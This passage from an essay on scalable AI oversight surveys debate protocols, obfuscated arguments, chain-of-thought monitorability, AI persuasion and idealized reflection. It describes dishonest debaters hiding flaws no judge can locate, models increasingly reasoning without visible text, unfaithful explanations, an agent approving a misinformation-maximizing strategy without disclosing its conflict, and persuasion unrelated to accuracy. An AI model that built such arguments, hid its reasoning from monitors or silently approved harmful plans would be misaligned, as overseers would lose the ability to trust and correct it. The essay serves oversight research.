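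In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. One system wrote the change, and the other says one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second replies that one step of the trace relies on a library that doesn't behave as described, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the program.

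In the tree of 11,111 nodes, a judge who follows one dispute from the root to the bottom reads ten answers at each of four levels. In an hour, she can spend a minute and a half on each of these 40 answers. She never sees the other 11,070 nodes. She accepts them because the opposing debater had every incentive to attack the weakest point, and this was the weakest point it could find. Her endorsement therefore depends on the claim that the opponent would have led her to any fatal flaw in the argument.

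### When nobody can find the flaw

That claim can be false. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and human debaters, and they fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix the problem of what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit cryptography challenge number. Quick tests prove that it has factors, but nobody has published what they are. An honest debater cites such a test to show that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but to say which, it would have to learn something about where the factors lie. If it could do that reliably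 at every level of the debate, it could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest argument contains a mistake somewhere, without being able to say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could probably learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They had more trouble with ordinary physics questions, such as one about a melting iceberg. In the strategy they describe, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false assumptions from which a false answer follows easily. The honest arguments on these questions were also long and fragile. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident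 to side with the honest debater on a single point at the bottom of the tree, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Spot checks help only if the flaws are common. Suppose the tree has 10,000 questions at the bottom and the judge checks 100 at random. If one answer is wrong, she has a 1% chance of finding it. If 100 are wrong, her chance of finding at least one is about 63%, and if 1,000 are wrong, she is almost sure to find one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument in this way only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either sort.

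This is a serious problem for informed endorsement, not just for one set of debate rules. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees nearly the same thing: a long argument, a claim that a flaw is unlikely, a claim that there is one somewhere, and sound steps wherever she looks. If she would accept the honest argument on this basis, she would also accept the dishonest one.

### Letting the critic give probabilities

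Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic only has to say how likely each step is to be right, rather than which step is wrong, as in ordinary debate. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. When the splitting ends, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's errors, but only when she correctly said whether his probability was too high or too low.

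Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice can only choose one at random, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, and she gains almost nothing. Like the author writing her preface, Bob thinks each claim is probably true but is sure that one of them is false. Under the old rules, he would have lost because he couldn't identify the false one.

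Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a soundness theorem: for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who wins on average and needs only moderately more computation than she does. The increase is guaranteed to be moderate only if each claim splits into few subclaims. With q subclaims per claim, their bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 64 when q is 2 but about a billion when q is 10, as in the tree above. Bob might need much less in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

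The completeness theorem, which protects an honest Alice, requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable at a step if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means a robust argument. In the researchers' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies find this. Overturning that conclusion requires discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones. If each favorable study is wrong with probability 1/4, the conclusion can therefore be certain to change, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. In an argument that needs all of its 100 premises, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each premise can make the conclusion certain to fail if no two errors occur together.

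If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. The researchers regard this as the safe way to fail, and say that one should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. That seems right for weighing evidence, but it also excludes long deductions that happen to be correct. Even for fairly stable arguments, the guaranteed reward for honesty can be tiny, because it is 1/ρ raised to the power d + 1, where d is the depth of the tree. With four levels and ρ = 4, it is about 0.001 on a scale where the last judgment is worth at most 1. With ρ = 10 it is 0.00001, which may be too small to train a model on.

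An earlier version of the result defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it for the July 2026 version. They now write that the protocol "mitigates" the problem of obfuscated arguments. This is fair, because the protocol keeps a judge from accepting a bad argument whose flaw nobody can find, but only by making her also reject good arguments that are equally fragile.

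### Accepting a claim without seeing how the model reached it

Zhang and colleagues ask when one person can accept a claim by questioning one model, with no opposing debater. They call their goal *verifiability without transparency*. The user relies on checks she carries out, without access to the model's internal state or any account of how it really reached its answer. She decides in advance how much evidence she will require. Each passed check adds to the evidence, and she rejects the claim if any check fails or if the rounds run out before she has enough.

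For this to work, somebody has to supply a limit on how often a check would pass a false claim, however cleverly the model responds, and a limit on how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Given both, the researchers prove that the chance of her ever accepting a false claim stays below a level she has chosen.

One example is an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements about rooms and speakers, and she checks requirements at random, possibly repeating some. If the schedule violates ten of them, 29 checks bring her chance of missing every violation below 5%. If it violates only one, she needs 299 checks to get below 5%, so she would do better to go through the whole list once.

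More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose that in 1% of rounds the model gives an inadequate answer or the organizer makes a mistake. The theory then guarantees a conflict-free schedule a 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, chance of passing 29 checks, but only a 5% chance of passing 299. Doubt therefore accumulates again, this time about the organizer's own checking.

Some checks are far more powerful than sampling. To test whether a table of numbers C is the product of tables A and B, one can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table passes five such tests at most once in 32. Zhang and colleagues give a matrix example in which five randomized checks meet both of their error targets, while multiplying everything out with the same total effort doesn't. They assumed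 how taxing each task is, and their simulations involved no people. It is also unclear how many real questions have checks this good. Matrix products do because a single error affects many possible tests, whereas a single overlooked injury affects one line of one report.

Zhang and colleagues' theory allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes, but it applies only to statements that are definitely true or false. It could cover the injury rate, but not how many extra injuries a migraine drug is worth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate can in principle take on such questions of value, because its mathematics treats the human judgments at the bottom of the tree as correct by definition, but this assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Neither theory fully covers the drug regulator's case, which involves both a fallible reviewer and a question of value.

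### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

All of this assumes a written argument to read or sample. When the components are language models, the most natural candidate is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that long reasoning has to pass through this text because the model needs it as working memory.

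That may still be true of reasoning that is long enough, but models can now do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. The trend will probably continue. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), links the ability to reason without written text to how well the underlying model predicts text, which developers are always trying to improve.

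A reader who spent five and a half years reading all 11,111 nodes would therefore see only what each component wrote, not all the reasoning. The structure of an amplified system makes a little more of the reasoning visible, because each run has to put into words whatever it passes to another. But the more a single run can do without writing it down, the fewer pieces a developer needs to divide a problem into, and the more of the reasoning happens within each piece.

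Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its answer can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it need not describe how the model actually arrived at the answer. An unfaithful explanation isn't always a sign of bad intent. Barnes and Christiano considered flagging any argument that differed from the debater's real grounds for belief, but gave up the idea because honest debaters also have to replace their intuitions with steps that a judge can follow. Shah and colleagues hoped that interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, would one day make it possible to test whether explanations are faithful, but wrote in 2025 that it could not yet do so.

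For the injury rate, the gap matters little. If a fresh copy of the reviewer can confirm the injury count from the reports, the rate is right, whatever happened inside the runs that first counted them. The gap matters more if she wants to know whether the system is trying to do what she wants, which is how Christiano defines alignment. Given the same sound argument for withdrawing the drug, she would accept the conclusion whether the system made the argument because it aims to protect patients or because it has learned that cautious recommendations please reviewers.

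## Whether acceptance after an explanation shows that the conclusion is right

Suppose a fresh copy of the reviewer reads the system's case for withdrawing the drug, finds nothing wrong with it, and signs. She may have signed because the reasoning is good, or because the system is good at producing text she will sign. Asking her which it was doesn't help much, since someone persuaded by a bad argument also thinks it is good.

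### How much one acceptance is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the dispute exact. Let T mean that the conclusion is true, F that it is false, and A that the reviewer accepts it after an explanation. Then:

odds of T after she accepts = odds of T before × P(A | T) / P(A | F)

Suppose the regulator starts from even odds that a conclusion is true. If a judge accepts 95% of true conclusions and 80% of false ones, her acceptance raises the probability that the conclusion is true to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If a second judge accepts 70% of true conclusions and 10% of false ones, her acceptance raises it to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or about 88%. The second judge's acceptance is much stronger evidence, even though she rejects 30% of true conclusions.

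The agreeable judge's refusals are still useful evidence, because she refuses 20% of false conclusions and only 5% of true ones. If true and false conclusions are equally likely beforehand, a conclusion she refuses is 80% likely to be false, compared with 75% for one the stricter judge refuses.

A high rate of endorsement proves little about whether a system's conclusions are right. If components accept 90% of the conclusions after reading the system's reasoning, they may be perfect judges of a system that is right 90% of the time, or they may accept 90% of whatever they read. To tell which, a developer needs to know how often the components accept false conclusions that the system has argued for as well as it can.

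### One advocate or two

Researchers have studied this mostly by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues, summarizing the experiments of 2023 and 2024, report that judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate when consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But debate did best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in 2024, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The drug reviewer is between a judge who can't see the text and one who can, because she may open any of the 400 reports but has time for only a few.

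*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and each offered one true and one false statement. Participants chose a statement, saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue either both sides or only one, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when Claude argued both sides. When it argued only one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

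If the single advocate defends the truth half the time, an accuracy of about 50% means that people accept false claims about as often as true ones. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then about 1, so their acceptance is no evidence that a claim is true. After a debate, they chose the right statement 58% of the time, which is better but still weak evidence. Confident judges did somewhat better. In a larger sample that included the group discussions, judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The debaters had only three turns of at most 100 words each, so we can't infer much from this result about a reviewer with a whole day to read.

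In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the solver choose its own answer, so no model had to defend an answer it had judged false. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 119 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out the rule behind a set of colored grids. It got 72 right and 47 wrong, and the weaker Opus 4.5 judged the answers. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the reported errors. Its last column applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds.

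| What the judge saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 65% | 40% | 62% |
| The answer and the solver's defense | 96% | 70% | 58% |
| The answer, the defense and a critic | 99% | 47% | 68% |

Hearing the solver's defense made the judge more accurate, cutting its errors from 37% of puzzles to 30%. But each acceptance became slightly less informative, because the judge now accepted nearly everything. The improvement came from its refusals, since it rejected 14 wrong answers and only 3 right ones. The difference between 62% and 58% is small for 119 puzzles. On programming problems with two of Alibaba's Qwen models, however, the defense made acceptance a little more informative. Adding a critic helped in both cases.

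### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that part of the trouble comes from what the explanation contains. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The most useful results concern the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged only 60% of these correctly, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its work.

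Without help, raters were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the AI fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right about 86% of the sentences it got right, but their odds of answering correctly on those it got wrong fell by more than half. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations from sources were right about 79.3% of the sentences it got right and 64.0% of those it got wrong. This was the only kind of help that improved raters' judgments when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong.

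If the AI's verdict is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, a rater's agreement raises the probability that it is right to about 65% for unaided raters and 69% for those who saw only evidence. For those who saw the full explanation, the researchers' regression implies roughly 60%. These raters agreed with the AI more often, but their agreement was weaker evidence that it was right.

The over-reliance occurred even though all the assisted raters had read warnings that the AI could be wrong, and paying a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce it. The benefit of showing evidence seems to depend on the rater. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practiced raters, evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence with its reasoning did harm.

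This complicates informed endorsement, which requires the component to follow the system's reasoning to its conclusion. The regulator could compromise by having the reviewer read the injury counts and the relevant reports and write down what she makes of them before she sees the system's argument.

### Persuasion without much regard for accuracy

An explanation from a very persuasive system is likely to raise acceptance of false conclusions, and current systems are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied nearly 19,000 text conversations involving 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about another topic, AI raised agreement by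 about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3. Of the people who had opposed the proposal before talking to an AI, 48% supported it afterwards.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

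Policy proposals aren't true or false in the way an injury rate is, so these experiments don't show how often people accept false conclusions. They do suggest that how strong a case seems to a reader is a poor guide to whether its claims are accurate. This matters for an amplified system with thousands of nodes because it can always produce more claims.

The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. Some of that is ordinary forgetting, and people forget good arguments too. Still, the drop raises the question of whether the reviewer's opinion should be the one she holds at the end of her workday or the one she would hold months later. A copy who works for a single day never has the chance to return to her earlier view.

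### When the reviewer is another copy

In an amplified system built from language models, most acceptances come from models judging the work of other models. Carro and colleagues studied this with panels of three or seven judges who read a debate, gave their answers, and then discussed the question. Some panels consisted entirely of runs of Claude Sonnet 4, which is close to what an amplified system would contain. The researchers told each judge to start from either a true or a false belief about the subject.

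In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The panels were balanced so that the majority was often wrong, so moving toward it wasn't reliably an improvement. Judges who were alone in being right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were alone in being wrong corrected theirs only 17.7% of the time, though that gap wasn't statistically significant once the researchers controlled for confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed different models, where minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. So building an amplified system out of copies of one model, as is usual, may be a bad way to get its members to correct each other.

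A reviewer can approve a plan even when it already has a better one. In the news recommender run that Shen and colleagues describe, the agent in charge of the ranking engine approved a colleague's strategy for maximizing misinformation. It had already written a more balanced algorithm for the engine, but it didn't mention the conflict. Reviewers on these software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the new work without comparing it with their own. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful go along with requests from other agents.

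One could say that this agent never gave informed endorsement, because it didn't really examine the plan. That is a fair defense of the concept, but it means somebody has to find out what a reviewer did before counting her approval. Adding another reviewer can even reduce the amount of checking. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts it reached after hearing only the solver, but in only 31% of those it reached after also hearing a critic. With the critic, it mostly summarized what the other two had said, and its accuracy hardly changed.

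### Approval that the intervention itself produced

An older form of this problem appears in philosophical debates about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see the wisdom of it. But if later consent of this kind can justify interference, it would also justify interventions that produce consent whatever their merits, such as successful brainwashing or a drug that makes everyone glad to have taken it.

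Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses a less exotic case. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting two weeks would remove the risk, and she strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and value having it more than having any other, including the healthy child she would have had by waiting. Her later approval would be sincere, but it gives her no reason to conceive now, since she would presumably be just as glad of the other child.

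Another of his characters, Cheragh, will regret her choice whether or not she writes her novel. Writing it will raise her literary standards and make her wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had. Her regret is useless as evidence about which choice is better because it would follow from either, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

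Acceptance that results from an explanation can still be evidence that the conclusion is right. Informed endorsement always results from an explanation, and so does everything people learn from a teacher. Whether to dismiss the acceptance depends on whether a bad explanation would have caused it just as easily.

The same question applies to the reviewer's values, where there may be no independent fact for Bayes' rule to work with. Suppose the system shows her accounts of people whom migraine has kept in dark rooms for years, and she raises her limit from five extra liver injuries per 10,000 patients to ten. She may have learned something about migraine that she ought to have known. But if accounts of liver failure would have lowered her limit to two, the new limit mainly reflects which accounts the system chose. Pettigrew proposes making such choices by taking a weighted average of the values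 of a person's different selves. Her original limit would then keep some weight, so the later one wouldn't settle the matter alone.

### Whether she would have refused

The best reply for a defender of informed endorsement is to grant all of this and add a condition. The reviewer's acceptance counts if she would have refused a false conclusion that the system had argued for equally well. This condition seems logically right to me, since it just requires P(A | F) to be low. It doesn't require her to have found the conclusion herself, and the regulator can test it.

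The regulator can test the reviewer by planting errors. She has the system write persuasive cases for conclusions she knows are false, mixes them with real ones, and sees which ones the reviewer signs. If the reviewer refuses all of 30 planted cases, the regulator can be 95% confident that the reviewer would accept fewer than about one in ten cases of that kind. For a reviewer who accepts 70% of true conclusions, that gives at least the 88% calculated earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tests, in which they instructed one model to defend wrong answers and had another act as the reviewer. The reviewer rejected most of the wrong answers. Reviewers may be less able to do this when the review is split among many people. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely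 about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable.

A person who plants errors to test a reviewer can't include a kind of mistake that they wouldn't recognize. Testing is harder still in an amplified system, because copies of the reviewer have usually checked the work before she sees it. Suppose that out of 100 false conclusions, 90 rest on careless errors and 10 on subtle ones, and that she accepts 2% of the first group and 90% of the second. A test that plants all 100 will find that she accepts about 11%. But the copies will let through only about two conclusions from the first group and nine from the second, and she will accept roughly three quarters of those. If she accepts 70% of true conclusions, her acceptance adds no evidence of correctness beyond the copies' check.

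The other test is to give her an opposing advocate. If both sides have equal skill and she still tends to choose the truth, something other than skill is influencing her choice. Carro and colleagues' debate results are modest evidence that people can do this. But in Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw two AI cases, one for each verdict, did only about as well as raters with no help. An opponent can also miss the flaw. In the puzzle experiment, the critic was the same model as the solver, and it agreed with 24 of the 47 wrong answers. When it endorsed a wrong answer, it had nearly always adopted the solver's framing of the problem and checked the answer within that framing.

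For questions of value, nobody can plant an answer that everyone knows to be wrong. But because the regulator has copies of the reviewer, she can show one fresh copy the system's best case for withdrawing the drug and another its best case for keeping it on sale, which she couldn't do with an ordinary person. If both copies sign, neither signature is strong evidence that the conclusion is right. If only the first signs, that is some evidence for withdrawal, provided the system put equal effort into both cases. The regulator would have trouble checking this, since a system biased toward withdrawal could deliberately write a poor case for keeping the drug.

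## Endorsement under idealized reflection

If the system shows a copy of the reviewer only its case for withdrawal, the copy judges without seeing the case against it. The regulator could instead ask about idealized endorsement, meaning what the reviewer would accept if she had read both cases and had unlimited time and information.

### Her own standards without her own limits

People often attribute idealized wishes to each other. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Most of us would say that Fred really wants box B. We are describing what Fred would choose if he knew one more fact, but this imagined Fred is so close to the real one that we hardly notice the substitution.

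The reviewer's "keep" looks a lot like Fred's request for box A, because she would choose withdrawal once she had the totals and applied her own limit of five extra injuries per 10,000 patients.

Under idealized reflection, a defender of the inheritance claim can let the system go beyond anything the reviewer would have said beforehand, and beyond any argument she has time to read, while her standards still decide what counts as a good answer. Advance agreement and informed endorsement could not allow this. Another reviewer, with a limit of twelve, would keep the drug after reflecting under the same conditions. Idealization also seems to deal with one-sided explanations. A system can shift a reviewer's limit by choosing which patients' accounts she reads, but it has much less room to do so if she reads them all.

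Some idealized conclusions are much further from the actual person than Fred's box B. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". At a short distance, the person would readily agree if somebody explained the conclusion. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first. At a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The tripled injury rate is at a short distance from the reviewer, but a system with thousands of nodes could reach conclusions at a very long distance from her.

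### A judgment that survives its own help

Christiano gave idealized reflection a precise form in his early work on what became HCH. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She can write programs, run experiments, consult friends and query a function J, which immediately returns an answer to any question. Christiano writes R[J] for the function that maps each question to her final answer. Since she can always copy J's answer, R[J] should be at least as good as J if she uses J sensibly.

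J is her *considered judgment* if J = R[J]. This means that if she works on any question for a few days with J's help, she reaches the answer J would have given, so more reflection of the same kind would not change it. Hubinger uses the same condition, M = Amp(M), to describe HCH. Here, the amplification step is the person's few days of work.

Christiano's example is chess. Suppose she wants to know whether White can force a win from some position. If White is to play, she lists the legal moves and asks J whether White can force a win from each resulting position. If any reply is yes, she answers yes. If Black is to play, she answers yes only if White can force a win after every legal move. If the position is checkmate, she reports who won. So if J is right about every position one move later, R[J] is right about this one. Her considered judgment is right about finished games, therefore about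 positions one move earlier, and so on back to the start.

She may be a terrible chess player. Working alone, she would have no idea whether White wins, and nobody could read the whole analysis in a lifetime. But the only standard in the analysis is the rules of chess, which she applies herself at every step. If most questions were like this one, idealized endorsement would be just what the inheritance claim needs.

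Christiano admits that most questions don't break down so neatly. Considered judgment also extends a person's thinking without giving her new facts. She can't work out exactly how much Mars weighs unless she already has the evidence or can collect it within a few days. In the drug review, J could count every injury in the 400 reports but might never discover injuries that a manufacturer left out. A reviewer with every relevant fact would know about them. Considered judgment and full information are therefore different idealizations, and they could support different recommendations about the same drug.

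### What Brouwer's theorem guarantees

Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a considered judgment always exists. By this theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region to itself maps at least one point to itself. Here, each point lists the probabilities that a randomized J gives to every possible answer to every question. Christiano limits questions and answers to a gigabyte each, so there are finitely many of them. If the person answering can consult J only finitely often in a few days, a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of her own answers, so the function from J to her answers is continuous, as the theorem requires.

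The theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, but not that there is only one or that any of them is good. Suppose the only question is whether to withdraw the drug, and the correct answer is "withdraw". Each time she asks, J independently replies "withdraw" with probability p. For four ways of using J, the table shows her probability of answering "withdraw" and the values of p at which that probability equals p.

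| How she uses J | Her probability of "withdraw" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its reply | p | every p from 0 to 1 |
| Says the opposite | 1 − p | 1/2 |
| Asks three times and follows the majority | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| The same, but one time in ten works out the right answer herself | 0.1 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³) | 1/6, 1/3 and 1 |

If she always copies J, she contributes nothing, and any answer counts as her considered judgment. If she always contradicts J, no J that gives a definite answer can match her, which is why the theorem needs randomized functions. Even if she follows the majority of three replies, which sounds more careful, a J that always answers "withdraw" and a J that always answers "keep" would both match her.

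The last row is more worrying because she sometimes reasons perfectly there, yet a J that gives the wrong answer five times out of six is still a fixed point. Her occasional good work exactly balances the errors she picks up from J. If she worked out the answer herself more than one time in nine, the bad fixed points would disappear and only the right answer would remain. Christiano makes a similar comparison with computing in the presence of errors, where the outcome depends on whether the correcting step removes more errors than it adds. He expects that careful people can remove more than they add.

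He also describes a much worse fixed point. Suppose anyone who reads some text V answers whatever question she is working on with V. If J replies V to everything and she always consults J, then she replies V to everything too, and J = R[J]. Christiano thinks anything so extreme is unlikely, because she can answer some questions directly and wouldn't reply to those with V. But partial versions become more plausible when she uses J to search through a huge number of possibilities. If she asks for the most convincing of all possible arguments, she may get one that is persuasive and false. Idealized reflection then has the same problem of manipulation, with far more arguments that could manipulate her.

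A commenter called cousin_it raised the same problem for HCH in the discussion below *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), writing that HCH might have many fixed points. These include one whose answer brainwashes the human into repeating it, and another whose answers reflect an irrational conviction that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano agreed that the definition of HCH doesn't always determine a single system. He replied that if there is a bad solution, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the good one on its own.

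One way to rule out bad solutions is to make the questions well-founded, meaning that each leads only to smaller ones and every chain ends in a question she answers unaided. Her answers to the smallest questions then determine her answers to the next smallest, and so on, so only one J is possible. Chess needs this precaution too, because two positions can lead back to each other. If she doesn't notice the loop, J can give almost any answer about both. She can avoid that by including in each question the number of moves left before the game counts as a draw.

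Well-founded questions make the answer unique, but they don't protect it from a persuasive falsehood that enters near the bottom. They also rule out a common way of reflecting, in which people revise a general principle because of a particular case and then revise their view of other cases because of the principle.

### The four-year-old

Christiano's other main doubt is whether the person is capable enough to benefit from reflection. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. She could consult J as often as she liked, but she wouldn't know what to ask or how to use the replies. She would also play chess terribly, even with J's help. An adult with only a few seconds per question might do no better.

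He hopes that adults with a few days are past a threshold he calls universality. An adult can ask J "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. She can also ask what she has overlooked, or which methods have worked on similar problems. In chess the threshold seems real, since anyone who can apply the rules reliably gets perfect results. In politics or ethics it is much harder to say whether one exists, and an adult who falls short of it might not be able to tell, just as the four-year-old doesn't notice what is missing from her view of political economy.

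Christiano remarks that even without universality, our considered judgment would probably be much wiser than we are. That may be good enough for someone who wants better advice, but it is a weaker basis for the inheritance claim, because a tree of well-meaning people could still share a limitation that none of them can see.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have long used idealized reflection to explain what it is for something to be good. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. His theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, and he concedes that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

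A simple version of this approach says that a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why this fails. Suppose a laborer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to spend his evenings on a theorem has little to do with what would be good for the laborer. To avoid this problem, Peter Railton treats the ideal self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want, given their actual situation.

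The philosopher Michael Smith also came to treat the idealized self as an adviser, and added that the desires of all such idealized people would have to converge. Without convergence, he thought, what is desirable would vary from person to person and morality wouldn't be objective. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024), he writes that the approach in his 1994 book now seems to him a dead end. He still holds a theory of this general kind, but hopes to derive it from the nature of agency.

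The adviser model suits the drug review better than the simple version does. The reviewer's ideal self has unlimited time, so she might want to keep the drug on sale while she studies another thousand patients. But the actual reviewer has to sign something today, so the test is what her ideal self would want her to sign.

### Why she should care

Suppose the regulator tells the reviewer, "You would accept the withdrawal if you knew everything and had thought about it for years." The reviewer could reasonably ask what that has to do with her.

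The reviewer's judgment of the injury rate should count for more after she has read all 400 reports, because the number of injuries doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and she is more likely to get it right. The philosopher David Enoch compares this to charging a watch's battery. We charge it because the time is independent of the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would not have this reason to charge it. The reviewer's limit of five injuries may be different from the injury rate, because her own attitudes may be what make a limit right for her. If so, it is unclear why her attitudes after long reflection should count for more than the ones she has now.

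The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how much its roles can differ. One modest role is to correct mistakes in how the reviewer applies what she already cares about. For example, she might have set her limit at five without knowing how bad migraine can be. Fred's diamond is a case of this kind. A more ambitious role is to give her new concerns, and Enoch's challenge is harder to meet there.

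Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with something that person cares about. But to understand all of the person's options fully, an ideal adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an empathetic adviser, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Norlin replies that whether real people would care about their adviser's wishes is an empirical question.

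Smith's part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) suggests one reason why they might. People deliberate in order to act. If somebody could judge an option desirable and still coherently ask why she should want it, deliberation would never lead to action. So a person who judges an option desirable will want it to some degree, unless exhaustion, despair or some other failure of rationality prevents it. If the reviewer agrees that "desirable" means what her ideal self would want for her, she can't treat the ideal self's advice as merely a fact about somebody else. But a person in Rosati's example could refuse to accept that definition.

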